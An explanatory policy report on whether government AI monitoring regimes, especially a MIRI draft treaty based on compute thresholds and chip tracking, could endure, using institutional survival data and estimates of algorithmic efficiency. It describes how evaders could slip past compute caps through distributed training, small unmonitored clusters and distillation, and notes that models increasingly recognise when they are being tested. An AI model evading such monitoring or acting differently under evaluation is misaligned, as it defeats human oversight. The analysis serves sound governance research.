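# Could a government monitoring regime for AI last indefinitely? Erosion, capture, repurposing and the designs meant to prevent them

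## What an AI monitoring regime would do, and what it means for one to be stable

An AI monitoring regime is the set of laws, agencies and technical tools with which governments observe the development of artificial intelligence and enforce limits on it. The lightest regimes are mostly paperwork, with companies filing a notice with an agency when they plan to train a very large model. In the heaviest, foreign inspectors work inside data centres and must approve a training run before it starts. Governments have run similar regimes for nuclear material and chemical weapons for decades. Proposals for AI regimes come mainly from people who fear that developers will build a system nobody can control, and who want a public body that can see this coming and stop it.

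Some of these proposals need the body to work for decades, because nobody knows how long it will take to make the most advanced systems safe. Durability is therefore a separate question from initial design, since an inspectorate that is well designed for its first year can be useless by its thirtieth.

### Why chips are the usual handle

To build a leading AI model, a developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and a very large number of specialised chips. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and people can work anywhere. Chips are physical objects that an inspector can count, and only a handful of firms can make advanced ones.

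*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes the hardware behind AI as of mid-2025. Nvidia's H100, then one of the most common AI chips, cost around $30,000 and needed the power and cooling of a data centre. The largest sites held hundreds of thousands of AI chips, drew as much electricity as a small city, and ran for months to train one leading model. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, did most of the fabrication, and one Dutch company, ASML, made a lithography machine essential to the process. By the page's estimate, a technically advanced country would need over a decade to copy this supply chain. A big site would also be hard to hide, since even 10,000 chips inside a mountain, running on diesel generators, would need about one tank truck of fuel every day.

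Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are less sure that governments could find a secret data centre, and prefer to track chips from the factory onward. This is partly because developers are getting better at distributed training, which means training one model across many scattered sites. If that continues, an inspector who looks only for giant buildings will miss a training run spread across smaller ones.

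Training runs are usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. The total FLOP in a run roughly indicates the model's scale, and a training compute threshold is the total above which a government monitors, licenses or bans the run. Regulators use this total as a proxy for what the finished model can do, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, but anyone can estimate the FLOP in advance. The proxy becomes less accurate over time as researchers learn to get the same ability from less computation.

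Verification means checking, by inspection or technical evidence, that a company or state follows a rule. For compute thresholds, Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which the data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and inspectors confirm the entries, for instance by re-running a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust. Any chip time left unexplained must be too little for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart concede that most of the technical tools for this need years of development, but they think physical access, with people and cameras on site, can often substitute for them.

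### A worked case: the MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose staff also produced both of those documents. MIRI wants to halt the race toward superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all intellectual tasks, so it has an interest in finding monitoring feasible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a full treaty text with commentary.

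The treaty sorts training runs by how much computation they use. It bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a strict limit, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the front of the field when the draft appeared, took about 3 × 10²⁴. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer may train only under supervision. It must hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the computation beforehand, use only techniques on an approved list, and wait for written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector who are both at the site. Training below 10²² FLOP needs no permission. A separate cap of 10²³ FLOP covers further training of existing models, because between 50 and 100 of them had passed the main limit by mid-2025 and many were free to download.

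To make the first rule enforceable, a second requires any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to sit in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues chose this limit because 16 H100s, running at half their theoretical speed, take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A hobbyist with unmonitored chips could therefore reach the supervised band, but reaching the forbidden one would take impractically long.

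A declared facility with 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. To be confident that no illegal run took place there in a given year, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.7 percent of the chips' time. The draft therefore calls for continuous monitoring, by some mix of resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and devices on the chips themselves. If the monitors can't tell what the chips are doing, the operator has to switch the chips off.

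The treaty also restricts research, the provision its drafters are least happy about. Hardware limits would fail if someone discovered how to train a dangerous model on far fewer chips, so the treaty controls or forbids work on more efficient training of general-purpose systems, on training methods that evade the thresholds, and on better AI chips. Applied work such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis stays legal. Each state would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview scientists and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

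An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, heads the regime. It acts only when all its members agree, and each member can veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the staff organisation that tracks chips and proposes changes to the thresholds. Parties that suspect a secret project may ask for a challenge inspection, and access must be granted within 24 hours of the Council calling for one. The regime is enforced through sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes against the offending hardware.

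The agreement has unlimited duration. A state may leave on twelve months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a research field with years of success at making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but they leave the details open. They acknowledge that the agreement could still end, citing the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which had no end date and which the United States left in 2019.

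### Lighter regimes, and what exists now

Most proposals are less demanding. A reporting duty requires developers to tell an agency what they are training or what has gone wrong, so the agency relies heavily on their honesty. Under pre-release testing, outside examiners test a finished model before the public can use it, which requires skilled staff but not inspectors living in data centres. Licensing is a stronger power because no one may train or release a system without official permission. Other people will want to influence an official who can block a multibillion-dollar product.

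In late 2026, the lighter forms of monitoring exist, but the heavier ones are mostly still proposals. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. California has a law calling for independent oversight of AI companies, which its governor moved to speed up in September, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The US government sees leading models before release under a formally voluntary framework. Mandatory national licensing in the United States and any international halt remain proposals, as does the federal evaluation programme in the Department of Energy that Hawley (2025) put before the Senate in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

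The most ambitious American bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. Firms would then have to file plans before development and get the department's approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary of the bill, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for firms. The bill is unlikely to pass in the current Congress.

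The MIRI draft's ban depends on a count of computing operations (FLOP), whereas the Sanders–Casar bill would outlaw any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the bill, points out that the sponsors' press release credits today's models with that capacity. The objection that the bill would ban existing systems looks sound on the wording. Casar says that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and if so the department would have to decide which ones count. A FLOP limit leaves officials much less to interpret than a capability test does, but it goes out of date sooner. A regime could therefore decay through an outdated limit or through the wide discretion that a capability test gives officials.

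### Three meanings of "stable"

"Stable" can mean that the organisation survives, with its staff, budget and legal existence intact. It can mean that the rule stays in force, whoever administers it. Or it can mean that the rule still prevents what it was made to prevent. The first two are easy to observe from outside, but the third often isn't.

A regime's institution, its rules and the protection it provides can last for different lengths of time. The world trade rules of 1947 outlived their original institutional arrangements when a 1994 agreement carried them over and set up the World Trade Organization to administer them. For AI, the more worrying case is one where the institution and the rules last but the protection doesn't. During the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and reported nothing amiss.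 Iraq was meanwhile running a secret weapons programme, partly at the same site, and outsiders learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The inspectors had fulfilled their mandate, but it had become too weak to deal with a state willing to build plants it didn't declare.

A regime can also stay strong but serve the wrong party. The US Civil Aeronautics Board licensed airlines and approved their fares, and between 1938 and 1978 it let no new carrier join the big interstate airlines. Travellers paid much less on routes within California and Texas, which the board did not regulate. The board stayed strong throughout this period, but the established airlines got most of the benefit from its regulation.

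Survival alone is a poor test of a regime's success, because rules can also last too long. The United States treated encryption as a "defense article" under its arms export regulations, and Scher and colleagues note that the government used those regulations to hold back private development and use of the technology until 1996. By then banks and online shops needed strong encryption for ordinary business. A monitoring regime for AI could likewise hold back ordinary uses of the technology if its restrictions stayed in place after the danger had passed.

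### How enforcement drifts

This report uses "enforcement drift" to mean a gradually widening gap between what a rule was meant to achieve and what its enforcers do. The term is not established in the literature, but political scientists have older and narrower concepts for how such gaps open.

Writing in 2004 about the American welfare state, Jacob Hacker described policy drift, in which a rule stays the same but its effect changes because circumstances change. For example, Congress left the federal minimum wage at $7.25 an hour from 2009 on, and by 2024 inflation had reduced its value by nearly a third. Drift can be deliberate, since opponents who lack the power to repeal a rule may only need to block updates to it.

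A FLOP threshold is vulnerable in this way, and MIRI's drafters know it. They let the head of the Technical Body tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, which requires the agreement of both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues present this consensus requirement as protection against pressure to relax the rules. But it also makes the rules harder to tighten, and if the two countries can't agree on a change, the threshold becomes looser every year as the technology advances.

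In the late 1980s, Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast explained how bureaucratic drift works. A statute is a bargain among the House, the Senate and the president. If the agency that carries it out moves policy away from that bargain in a direction the Senate likes, the change can last, because correcting it would normally take a new statute and the Senate won't pass one. An agency can therefore depart from its mandate as long as one of the three likes the change enough to block a correction.

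On this point the MIRI draft is sturdier than an ordinary American agency, because either council member, acting alone, can veto a decision of the Technical Body. But a veto applies only to decisions, so it can't stop an inspector from gradually checking the power logs less carefully.

Coalitional drift, a concept that Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle set out in 1989, can occur even when the agency is entirely faithful to its mandate. The politicians who passed the law lose office, and their successors want something else from the agency, so they cut its budget, appoint a more lenient head or rewrite its instructions. Horn and Shepsle's main point was that the remedies for the two kinds of drift work against each other. Legislators can control an agency through close oversight and budgets that need regular renewal, but whoever wins the next election inherits that control. If they insulate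 the agency instead, nobody can easily correct it when it departs from its mandate on its own. MIRI's draft provides for close control. The Executive Council adopts the budget by consensus and each member can veto the staff's decisions, so one government changing its mind would be enough to stop the work.

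## How long the regime would have to last, and how long institutions survive

How much drift matters depends on how long the regime has to last. A gap that takes forty years to open wouldn't threaten a ten-year pause, but it could ruin an open-ended moratorium. Most people who want the strictest limits on AI don't want them to be permanent, but they disagree about how much time they need and what the time is for.

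### What the advocates are asking for

*Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No." Researchers would probably find much more efficient ways to build AI, perhaps by studying existing models, or some rogue actor would eventually get around the ban. The page predicts that the same research would teach people how to build AI safely only when it was too late, because a partial understanding, good enough to make AI much cheaper but not to control it, would arrive long before a complete one.

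They also think the regime shouldn't last forever. They guess that keeping humanity at its present level indefinitely would require draconian control of what people think and do. Even without such control, they would consider it a poor choice, because they want humanity's descendants to explore the stars and become whatever they wish.

The regime therefore needs an exit, and MIRI's staff propose making people smarter. Scientists normally learn by trial and error, but MIRI's staff believe that the step to superintelligence has to succeed on the first try, because a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. They also believe that today's scientific community is badly suited to such a problem. They want the regime to last long enough for biotechnology to produce researchers with far better judgement, who would never predict that an engineering project will finish on time and under budget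 unless it will. *If Anyone Builds It* presents this as the best plan it can offer, allows that other routes exist, and gives no timeline more specific than "multiple decades".

The plan has a timing problem. If the engineering is done on embryos, the first people to benefit will need about 25 years to grow up and train, on top of the years it takes to develop the technique. Greater intelligence also might not bring the right kind of judgement, since plenty of very intelligent people are terrible at predicting when a project will finish.

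Other MIRI staff describe the exit differently. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes a Halt, an internationally enforced moratorium on frontier AI. It would last until the field has "justified confidence" that development can resume without catastrophe. Barnett and Scher expect this could take decades of dedicated research, and they list "not a complete strategy" among the Halt's drawbacks. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) divides the process into a short pause, which gives governments time to set up a stable regime, and a long moratorium, during which narrow AI for medicine and biology could continue.

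Other proposals have shorter timescales. *A Narrow Path*, a plan for dealing with extinction risk from AI, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, but its second phase is an international oversight system that "does not collapse over time". The ban could therefore end while the monitoring continues indefinitely. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors want to slow AI development, and Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

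These plans need very different institutions. Ordinary government bodies often last ten years. A system that never collapses has no precedent.

### The arithmetic of survival

The hazard rate is the chance that an institution which has survived so far fails in the next year. If it stays at 1 percent, the chance of surviving n years is 0.99ⁿ, which is 61 percent for 50 years, 37 percent for 100 and about 0.004 percent for 1,000.

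A 1 percent annual risk is also optimistic for a body that can fail in several ways. If the regime faced five independent causes of failure, such as capture by industry, a hostile government, a rival state's withdrawal, an obsolete threshold and careless inspectors, and each had a 1 percent chance of ending it in any year, its chance of lasting 50 years would be only 8 percent. In practice, one crisis can set off several of these causes at once, so the combined risk would be somewhat lower than the sum.

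An institution that faces a constant hazard, however small, cannot last forever. Its chance of surviving to a given date is e^(−H), where H is the total hazard up to that date. If H grows without limit, that chance falls toward zero, so permanent survival is possible only if the hazard shrinks fast enough for H to stay finite. A hazard that starts at 1 percent a year and halves every 20 years does this, since its total over all time is about 0.29, which gives a survival chance of about 75 percent. A hazard that declines more slowly may not, as the third row below shows.

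| Yearly hazard | Survives 50 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% throughout | 61% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| Five independent causes, 1% each | 8% | 0.7% | almost 0 | 0 |
| 1% at first, falling as 1/(100 + age in years) | 67% | 50% | 9% | 0 |
| 1% at first, halving every 20 years | 79% | 76% | 75% | 75% |

In the last row, most of the danger is over within 50 years. An AI regime seems unlikely to follow that pattern. Its officials would gain experience and governments might get used to the rules, which could lower the hazard. But the reasons behind MIRI's "No" suggest the hazard would rise over time, because cheaper training methods and more time for evaders would both increase it.

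### A race between solution and failure

A temporary regime succeeds if a solution arrives before the regime fails. In the simplest model, a solution arrives at a constant yearly rate m and the regime fails at a constant yearly rate f, so the chance that the solution comes first is m/(m + f). If on average a solution would take 30 years and the regime would last 50, then m is 1/30, f is 1/50, and the chance of success is 62.5 percent.

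A regime that lasts longer on average than the problem takes to solve can therefore still end before the problem is solved more than a third of the time. If the problem takes an average of 30 years to solve, the regime would need an average life of 270 years to outlast it nine times out of ten.

The constant rates make a solution as likely in the first year as in the thirtieth, so the worked case has a 28 percent chance of one within ten years. This can't be right for a plan that depends on children growing up. If no solution is possible for 20 years and one then takes another ten on average, the mean is still 30 years, but the chance of success drops to 56 percent because the model no longer includes solutions in the first 20 years.

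The model also treats the rates f and m as independent. The research limits in MIRI's draft treaty might hold back safety work too, so a stricter regime could lower both rates. A discovery about how AI models work could raise both. Somebody also has to recognise the solution. If governments lift the ban because of a safety method that turns out not to work, the model would count that failure as a success.

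### How long other institutions have lasted

Nobody has run an AI monitoring regime, so any estimate of f has to come from other institutions. Constitutions are a reasonable place to start, because their drafters usually want them to last.

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) counts 792 constitutional systems in independent states since 1789. Countries had replaced 518 of them and formally suspended another 82, leaving 192 in force. Half had ended by age 18, and about a fifth reached 50. Their 2009 book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the median lifespan at 19 years, which a constant hazard of about 3.6 percent a year would produce. If the AI regime in the worked case had this hazard instead of 2 percent, its chance of winning the race would fall from 62.5 to about 48 percent.

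The worldwide figure combines regions that differ widely. In the 2007 data, constitutions lasted an average of 32 years in Western Europe, 12 in Latin America and 10 in Africa. Jones, a law lecturer at the University of Liverpool, found a mean of 43 years for Western Europe, the United States and Canada. Very old constitutions are rare everywhere. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) cites research by Ginsburg and Melton that found only 14 of about 900 constitutions had ever reached 100 years. Many of the others, however, were too young to have done so.

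Constitutions that were easier to amend were much more likely to last. Elkins and colleagues estimated from each constitution's rules how likely an amendment was. Constitutions one standard deviation above the average likelihood had a 70 percent chance of reaching 50 years, compared with 13 percent for those one standard deviation below it. At first sight, this suggests the MIRI draft would be less likely to last, because it lets either of two governments block a change.

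But a constitution can survive because politicians are able to amend its limits. Presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia used amendments to get past limits on their time in office. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela couldn't get amendments through, so they replaced the constitution. The first three constitutions count as survivors and the other two as deaths, even though all five presidents got past the limits. An AI treaty whose members kept raising the compute threshold would also count as a survivor in data like these.

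Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study undercounted how many US federal agencies had ended. It compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, 421 in all, and found that only 27 had ended. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) explains that this method missed many agencies that were founded and abolished between those years. An agency that lasted from 1935 to 1950, for example, would appear on neither list. Kaufman also looked only at agencies inside executive departments, which may be more durable than independent ones.

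Lewis instead followed the 426 agencies created from 1946 onward that appear in the government's manual. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended, which is 59 percent, although the article gives 62. Together the agencies existed for roughly 6,500 years, so an average of just under 4 percent ended each year, close to the figure for constitutions. Excluding agencies that Congress or the president had meant to be temporary did not change Lewis's results on what puts an agency at risk. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.

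An international AI regime would most resemble an intergovernmental organisation. States founded 561 of these between 1815 and 2005, and 218 of them, or 39 percent, had ceased to exist by 2015, after lasting 23 years on average. Technical bodies survived best, and several from the nineteenth century, such as the Universal Postal Union, still operate. Security organisations, including disarmament bodies, seem to have survived worst, and states tended not to replace them. An AI regime would do technical work for a security purpose, so it isn't obvious which group it belongs with. Its importance might protect it. *The Death of Major International Organizations* reports that major organisations dissolve at considerably lower rates than minor ones, and that 21 major organisations have dissolved since 1815.

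Organisations also end in clusters. In the 1940s, 29 percent of existing organisations ended, or about 3.4 percent a year, compared with 5 percent in the 1980s, or about 0.5 percent a year. A regime founded in a calm period could therefore look very safe for decades and then face most of its lifetime risk in a few years of war or upheaval.

### Do institutions get safer with age?

An institution can last indefinitely only if its yearly risk of ending falls as it ages, and the evidence that older institutions are safer is mixed. International organisations are most fragile in their first three decades, and the risk levels off at around fifty years. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) found that the risk for American agencies rises at first and peaks about five years after they are created. The paper's explanation is that ending an agency is costly and hard to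 reverse, so politicians wait until they have seen enough failures to be confident that the agency is a bad one.

I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) quotes the book's estimates that a constitution's risk of dying peaks at age fifteen, at 27 deaths per 1,000, and falls to 20 per 1,000 at age fifty. Those rates are too low to fit the book's own median, since a yearly risk that never rose above 2.7 percent would leave more than half of constitutions alive at 25. The rise and later fall in risk may still be informative.

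Even where the hazard falls with age, the founders of a new regime can't count on their regime becoming safer as it ages. If half the institutions in a group have a fixed hazard of 5 percent a year and half have 1 percent, the average hazard starts at 3 percent. After 50 years most of the fragile ones are gone, and the survivors' average is about 1.5 percent, although no single institution has become safer. The historical data mix this sorting effect with any real benefit of age.

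Survival statistics also cannot settle whether any institution will last forever. Lewis points out that hazard models of this kind assume that every surviving agency will eventually end. The longest of these records covers about two centuries, which is enough to judge a plan for twenty or fifty years but provides very little evidence about whether *A Narrow Path*'s permanent oversight system would last.

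### Alive but not working

All of these figures count an institution as a success as long as it exists. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, tried to measure whether international organisations were also doing their job. Gray studied 70 organisations meant to promote free trade among their members, and used a standard economic model to predict how much the members would trade without the organisation, given the size of their economies, the distances between them and their shared languages and history. Gray classed an organisation as a zombie if it still met but its members traded less than the model predicted.

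About 52 percent were alive and functioning, 38 percent were zombies and 10 percent were dead, so an organisation that had stopped working was almost four times as likely to be a zombie as to be dead. The test is rough, because trade can fall short for reasons outside a secretariat's control, and some zombies did useful work in other fields. The Economic Community of West African States, for example, achieved little on trade but became an effective peacekeeping body.

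Gray could compare trade figures with a prediction, but AI inspectors would have no similar benchmark, and a clean report from them could mean as little as the clean reports from Iraq did in the 1980s. If Gray's proportions held even roughly for AI monitoring, the death rates for constitutions and agencies would badly understate how often the protection fails.

### Which failures would be final

The death rates may overstate the danger, because an institution's work often continues after the institution ends. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 and gave its remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. Of the 218 dead international organisations, 101 merged with another body or had a successor. Lewis counts an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions have all changed, even if its staff and some of its functions carry on.

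Most institutions can also survive a gap in their work. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade body, stopped meeting in 1994 after Libya refused to take over the presidency, and it did not meet in full again until 2012. Its members lost eighteen years of possible cooperation but could then resume it. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, a lapse that long in an AI regime might lead to human extinction.

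The risk for AI is therefore the rate of lapses multiplied by the chance that somebody builds a dangerous system before governments repair the lapse. If the regime lapses at the constitutional rate of 3.6 percent a year and one lapse in ten ends in disaster, the chance of getting through 50 years without a disaster is about 83 percent. That chance falls to 16 percent if every lapse ends in disaster.

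A real regime would fall somewhere between those figures, depending mostly on how quickly governments could restore it after a lapse and how quickly a developer could exploit the lapse. A developer who already had the chips could finish a leading training run during a year-long political dispute. If governments had dismantled the large clusters first, the developer would have to rebuild them, which would give governments more time to reinstate inspectors.

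## How technical progress weakens a fixed rule

A fixed limit on training computation is vulnerable to policy drift because researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from each FLOP. Even an honest, well-funded inspectorate can't prevent this through stricter inspections.

### How the limit loosens

A model's ability depends on how much computation its developer uses and how efficiently. Researchers multiply the two to get "effective compute". Efficiency improves when they find better model designs, clean up the training data, or use a strong existing model to produce training data for a new one, which is called distillation. If efficiency triples every year, a developer who spends 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft treaty allows, gets a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP the year before. After five years, the same amount of computation produces a model that would have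 taken about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start.

*The Closing Window*, by MIRI's Peter Barnett (2026), describes two problems that follow. First, in facilities that inspectors already watch, a permitted training run eventually produces a dangerous model, so governments have to lower the threshold. Second, training a dangerous model takes less and less computation, until a cluster too small to need registration can do it. Lowering the threshold does little about such clusters, because no inspector is there to enforce it. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough, Barnett thinks limits on computation would probably be unworkable.

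Cheaper hardware lets more people afford the largest unmonitored cluster, but it doesn't raise the legal limit on computing capacity. The MIRI draft defines that limit by computing capacity, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two H100s. Peter Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cites growth in computing performance per dollar of about 1.3 times a year. At that rate, the cost of the largest unmonitored cluster would fall from $500,000 in 2025 to about $36,000 ten years later.

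Regulators may also feel pressure to raise a threshold, because leading developers use more computation every year and more of their models cross any fixed line. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act allows updates to its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold but contains no formula for them, and that one group of researchers has recommended raising it to 10²⁶. Raising it might keep the caseload manageable, but it would further weaken a limit that efficiency gains were already weakening. Testing finished models instead of counting FLOP has its own weakness, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, a problem the UK AI Security Institute reported on in December 2026.

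### How fast the required computation falls

Peter Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The estimates vary so widely partly because they measure different things.

The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. It covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Two other approaches give similar numbers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that better algorithms made models about 3 times cheaper to run each year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimated about 3.5.

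The figure of 60 comes from Scher (2025), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training. For each level of benchmark performance, Scher measured how quickly the smallest amount of computation used to reach it fell. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average was almost 60-fold. Individual levels ranged from about 2 to about 30,000, which suggests that a few unusual models can distort the result. After a critic objected to two models trained with unusually large amounts of computation, Scher removed them and the average fell to 44. Scher's overall estimate is 20, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

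This method measures catch-up, or how quickly others can reproduce at low cost what somebody has already done at high cost. That is the right quantity for a monitoring regime, at least at first, because an evader would be trying to reproduce existing abilities. But catch-up depends partly on distillation from bigger models. If a ban stopped developers from training bigger models, evaders could still distill from today's models, but no better ones would become available.

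Anson Ho reviewed the evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Developers often don't publish how much computation they used, and benchmarks become too easy before anyone can follow a trend on them for long. Ho's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50, though Ho says the guess might change from day to day.

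Progress looks much slower in small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different combinations of recipe and dataset with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Efficiency improved by a factor of only 1.57 a year, mostly because the data got better. They warn that some improvements help only in larger models, and that their study leaves out newly collected data, AI-generated data, and the later stages of training.

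### What a small cluster could do

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. Sixteen of them, running for a year (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) at 40 percent of full speed, supply about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, ten times the EU's threshold, needs 500 times as much. If the required computation falls by a factor of g each year, a year on sixteen H100s will be enough after ln 500 / ln g years.

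Scher and colleagues expect the treaty's limit to hold back less. They estimate that 16 H100s need 7.3 days for 10²² FLOP, which implies about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is roughly twice as fast, and chips running at 50 percent of full speed. The table gives the waiting time for both cases.

| Yearly fall in required computation | Basis | Years until 16 H100s suffice (2 × 10²³ FLOP a year) | Same, at 5 × 10²³ |
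|---|---|---|---|
| 60× | Scher's higher result | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 20× | Scher's overall expectation | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 10× | Ho's best guess | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 3× | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| 1.57× | Patel and Han's small models | 14 | 12 |
| 1.3× | Assumed effect of research limits | 24 | 20 |

The choice of arithmetic matters much less than the rate of progress. The last row, which a long moratorium would need, rests on an assumption, because no study has measured how much legal limits on research would slow the field. The nearest evidence is an estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) that efficiency at 10¹⁶ FLOP may have improved only about 20-fold in ten years, or 1.35-fold a year. That estimate covers very small models in an open research field, so it's a weak guide to larger models in a restricted one.

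The calculation also assumes that the danger begins at 10²⁶ FLOP at today's efficiency, but nobody knows the real threshold. If it were ten times higher, the regime would gain about two years at a rate of 3 and almost nine at a rate of 1.3. Memory may also constrain an evader. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of fast memory, whereas the largest open models take up about 1 terabyte and need several times as much during training. The evader would have to fit the same ability into a smaller model.

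Other assumptions make the table overstate how long the regime would work. It assumes the evader has only one cluster and one year. Distributed training could let several small clusters work as one larger one, and at a rate of 3, ten of them would cut the wait from 5.7 years to 3.6. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each problem (inference scaling), which a limit on training computation doesn't cover.

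### Which losses governments could reverse

*The Closing Window* describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and grades how easily they could undo each one.

| Grade | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient algorithms; new ways of building AI, including inference scaling; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of a model that can operate without people |
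| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; distributed training; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; influence of AI companies; states refusing inspection; weak deterrence |

Everything in the top row is knowledge or software. Governments can find and seize chips, at least in principle, but they can't make people forget an algorithm. Models are almost as hard to withdraw, because training creates many copies across many chips. A state that had deleted every copy would have no reliable way to prove it to a rival.

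Peter Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help someone build a harmful one, even if it is harmless itself. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. Once a catastrophically dangerous model existed, inspectors who had only needed to watch large data centres would have to watch those small clusters too.

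The grades are one researcher's judgement, and the failures graded reversible could be more serious than that label suggests. A government that refuses inspections can change its mind five years later, but it can't undo discoveries that its scientists made in the meantime. The paper recognises these links, noting that failed research restrictions, for instance, can lead directly to better distributed training and more efficient algorithms. It also warns that nobody can currently identify the point of no return for any pathway, so it recommends that governments start tracking chips before deciding whether to restrain AI.

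### Do limits on computation slow the research itself?

Researchers need chips for their experiments, so a compute cap might also slow the progress that undermines it. Peter Barnett tested this idea against past progress in the 2025 study of innovations. He listed 36 improvements to pretraining in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers how much computation and hardware each had taken to develop.

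A cap of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of the 36 algorithmic innovations studied, as would a cap at the computation used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. Nine of the 36 took almost no computation to develop, often because they were just faster ways to do the same arithmetic. Peter Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The study leaves out failed experiments and much of the later work needed to confirm that an idea works in large models, so it understates how much computation the researchers used. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would find ways to use less computation. The computation used to develop each innovation was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would use 10²⁴ FLOP, and a cap that would have been harmless in 2020 would start to hinder research.

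Gundlach and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion for compute caps. They trained small models using the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, and the LSTM, which it replaced. The Transformer was about 8 times more efficient at an easy target and 29 times more efficient at a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. They extrapolated to about 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, and attributed most of the efficiency gains they could account for to the Transformer and to a better balance between model size and data. Both help more at larger scales. If they are right, much of what looked like a steady stream of new ideas came from applying a couple of old ones with more computation, which a cap would stop. But their experiments were tiny, and Ho points out that the result extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude.

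The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Transformer's inventors trained their models on one machine with eight P100 chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100, so no plausible cap would have prevented the invention. A cap might have stopped anyone from discovering how well the Transformer worked at large scale, but it can no longer prevent such discoveries for any idea that companies have already tried at that scale.

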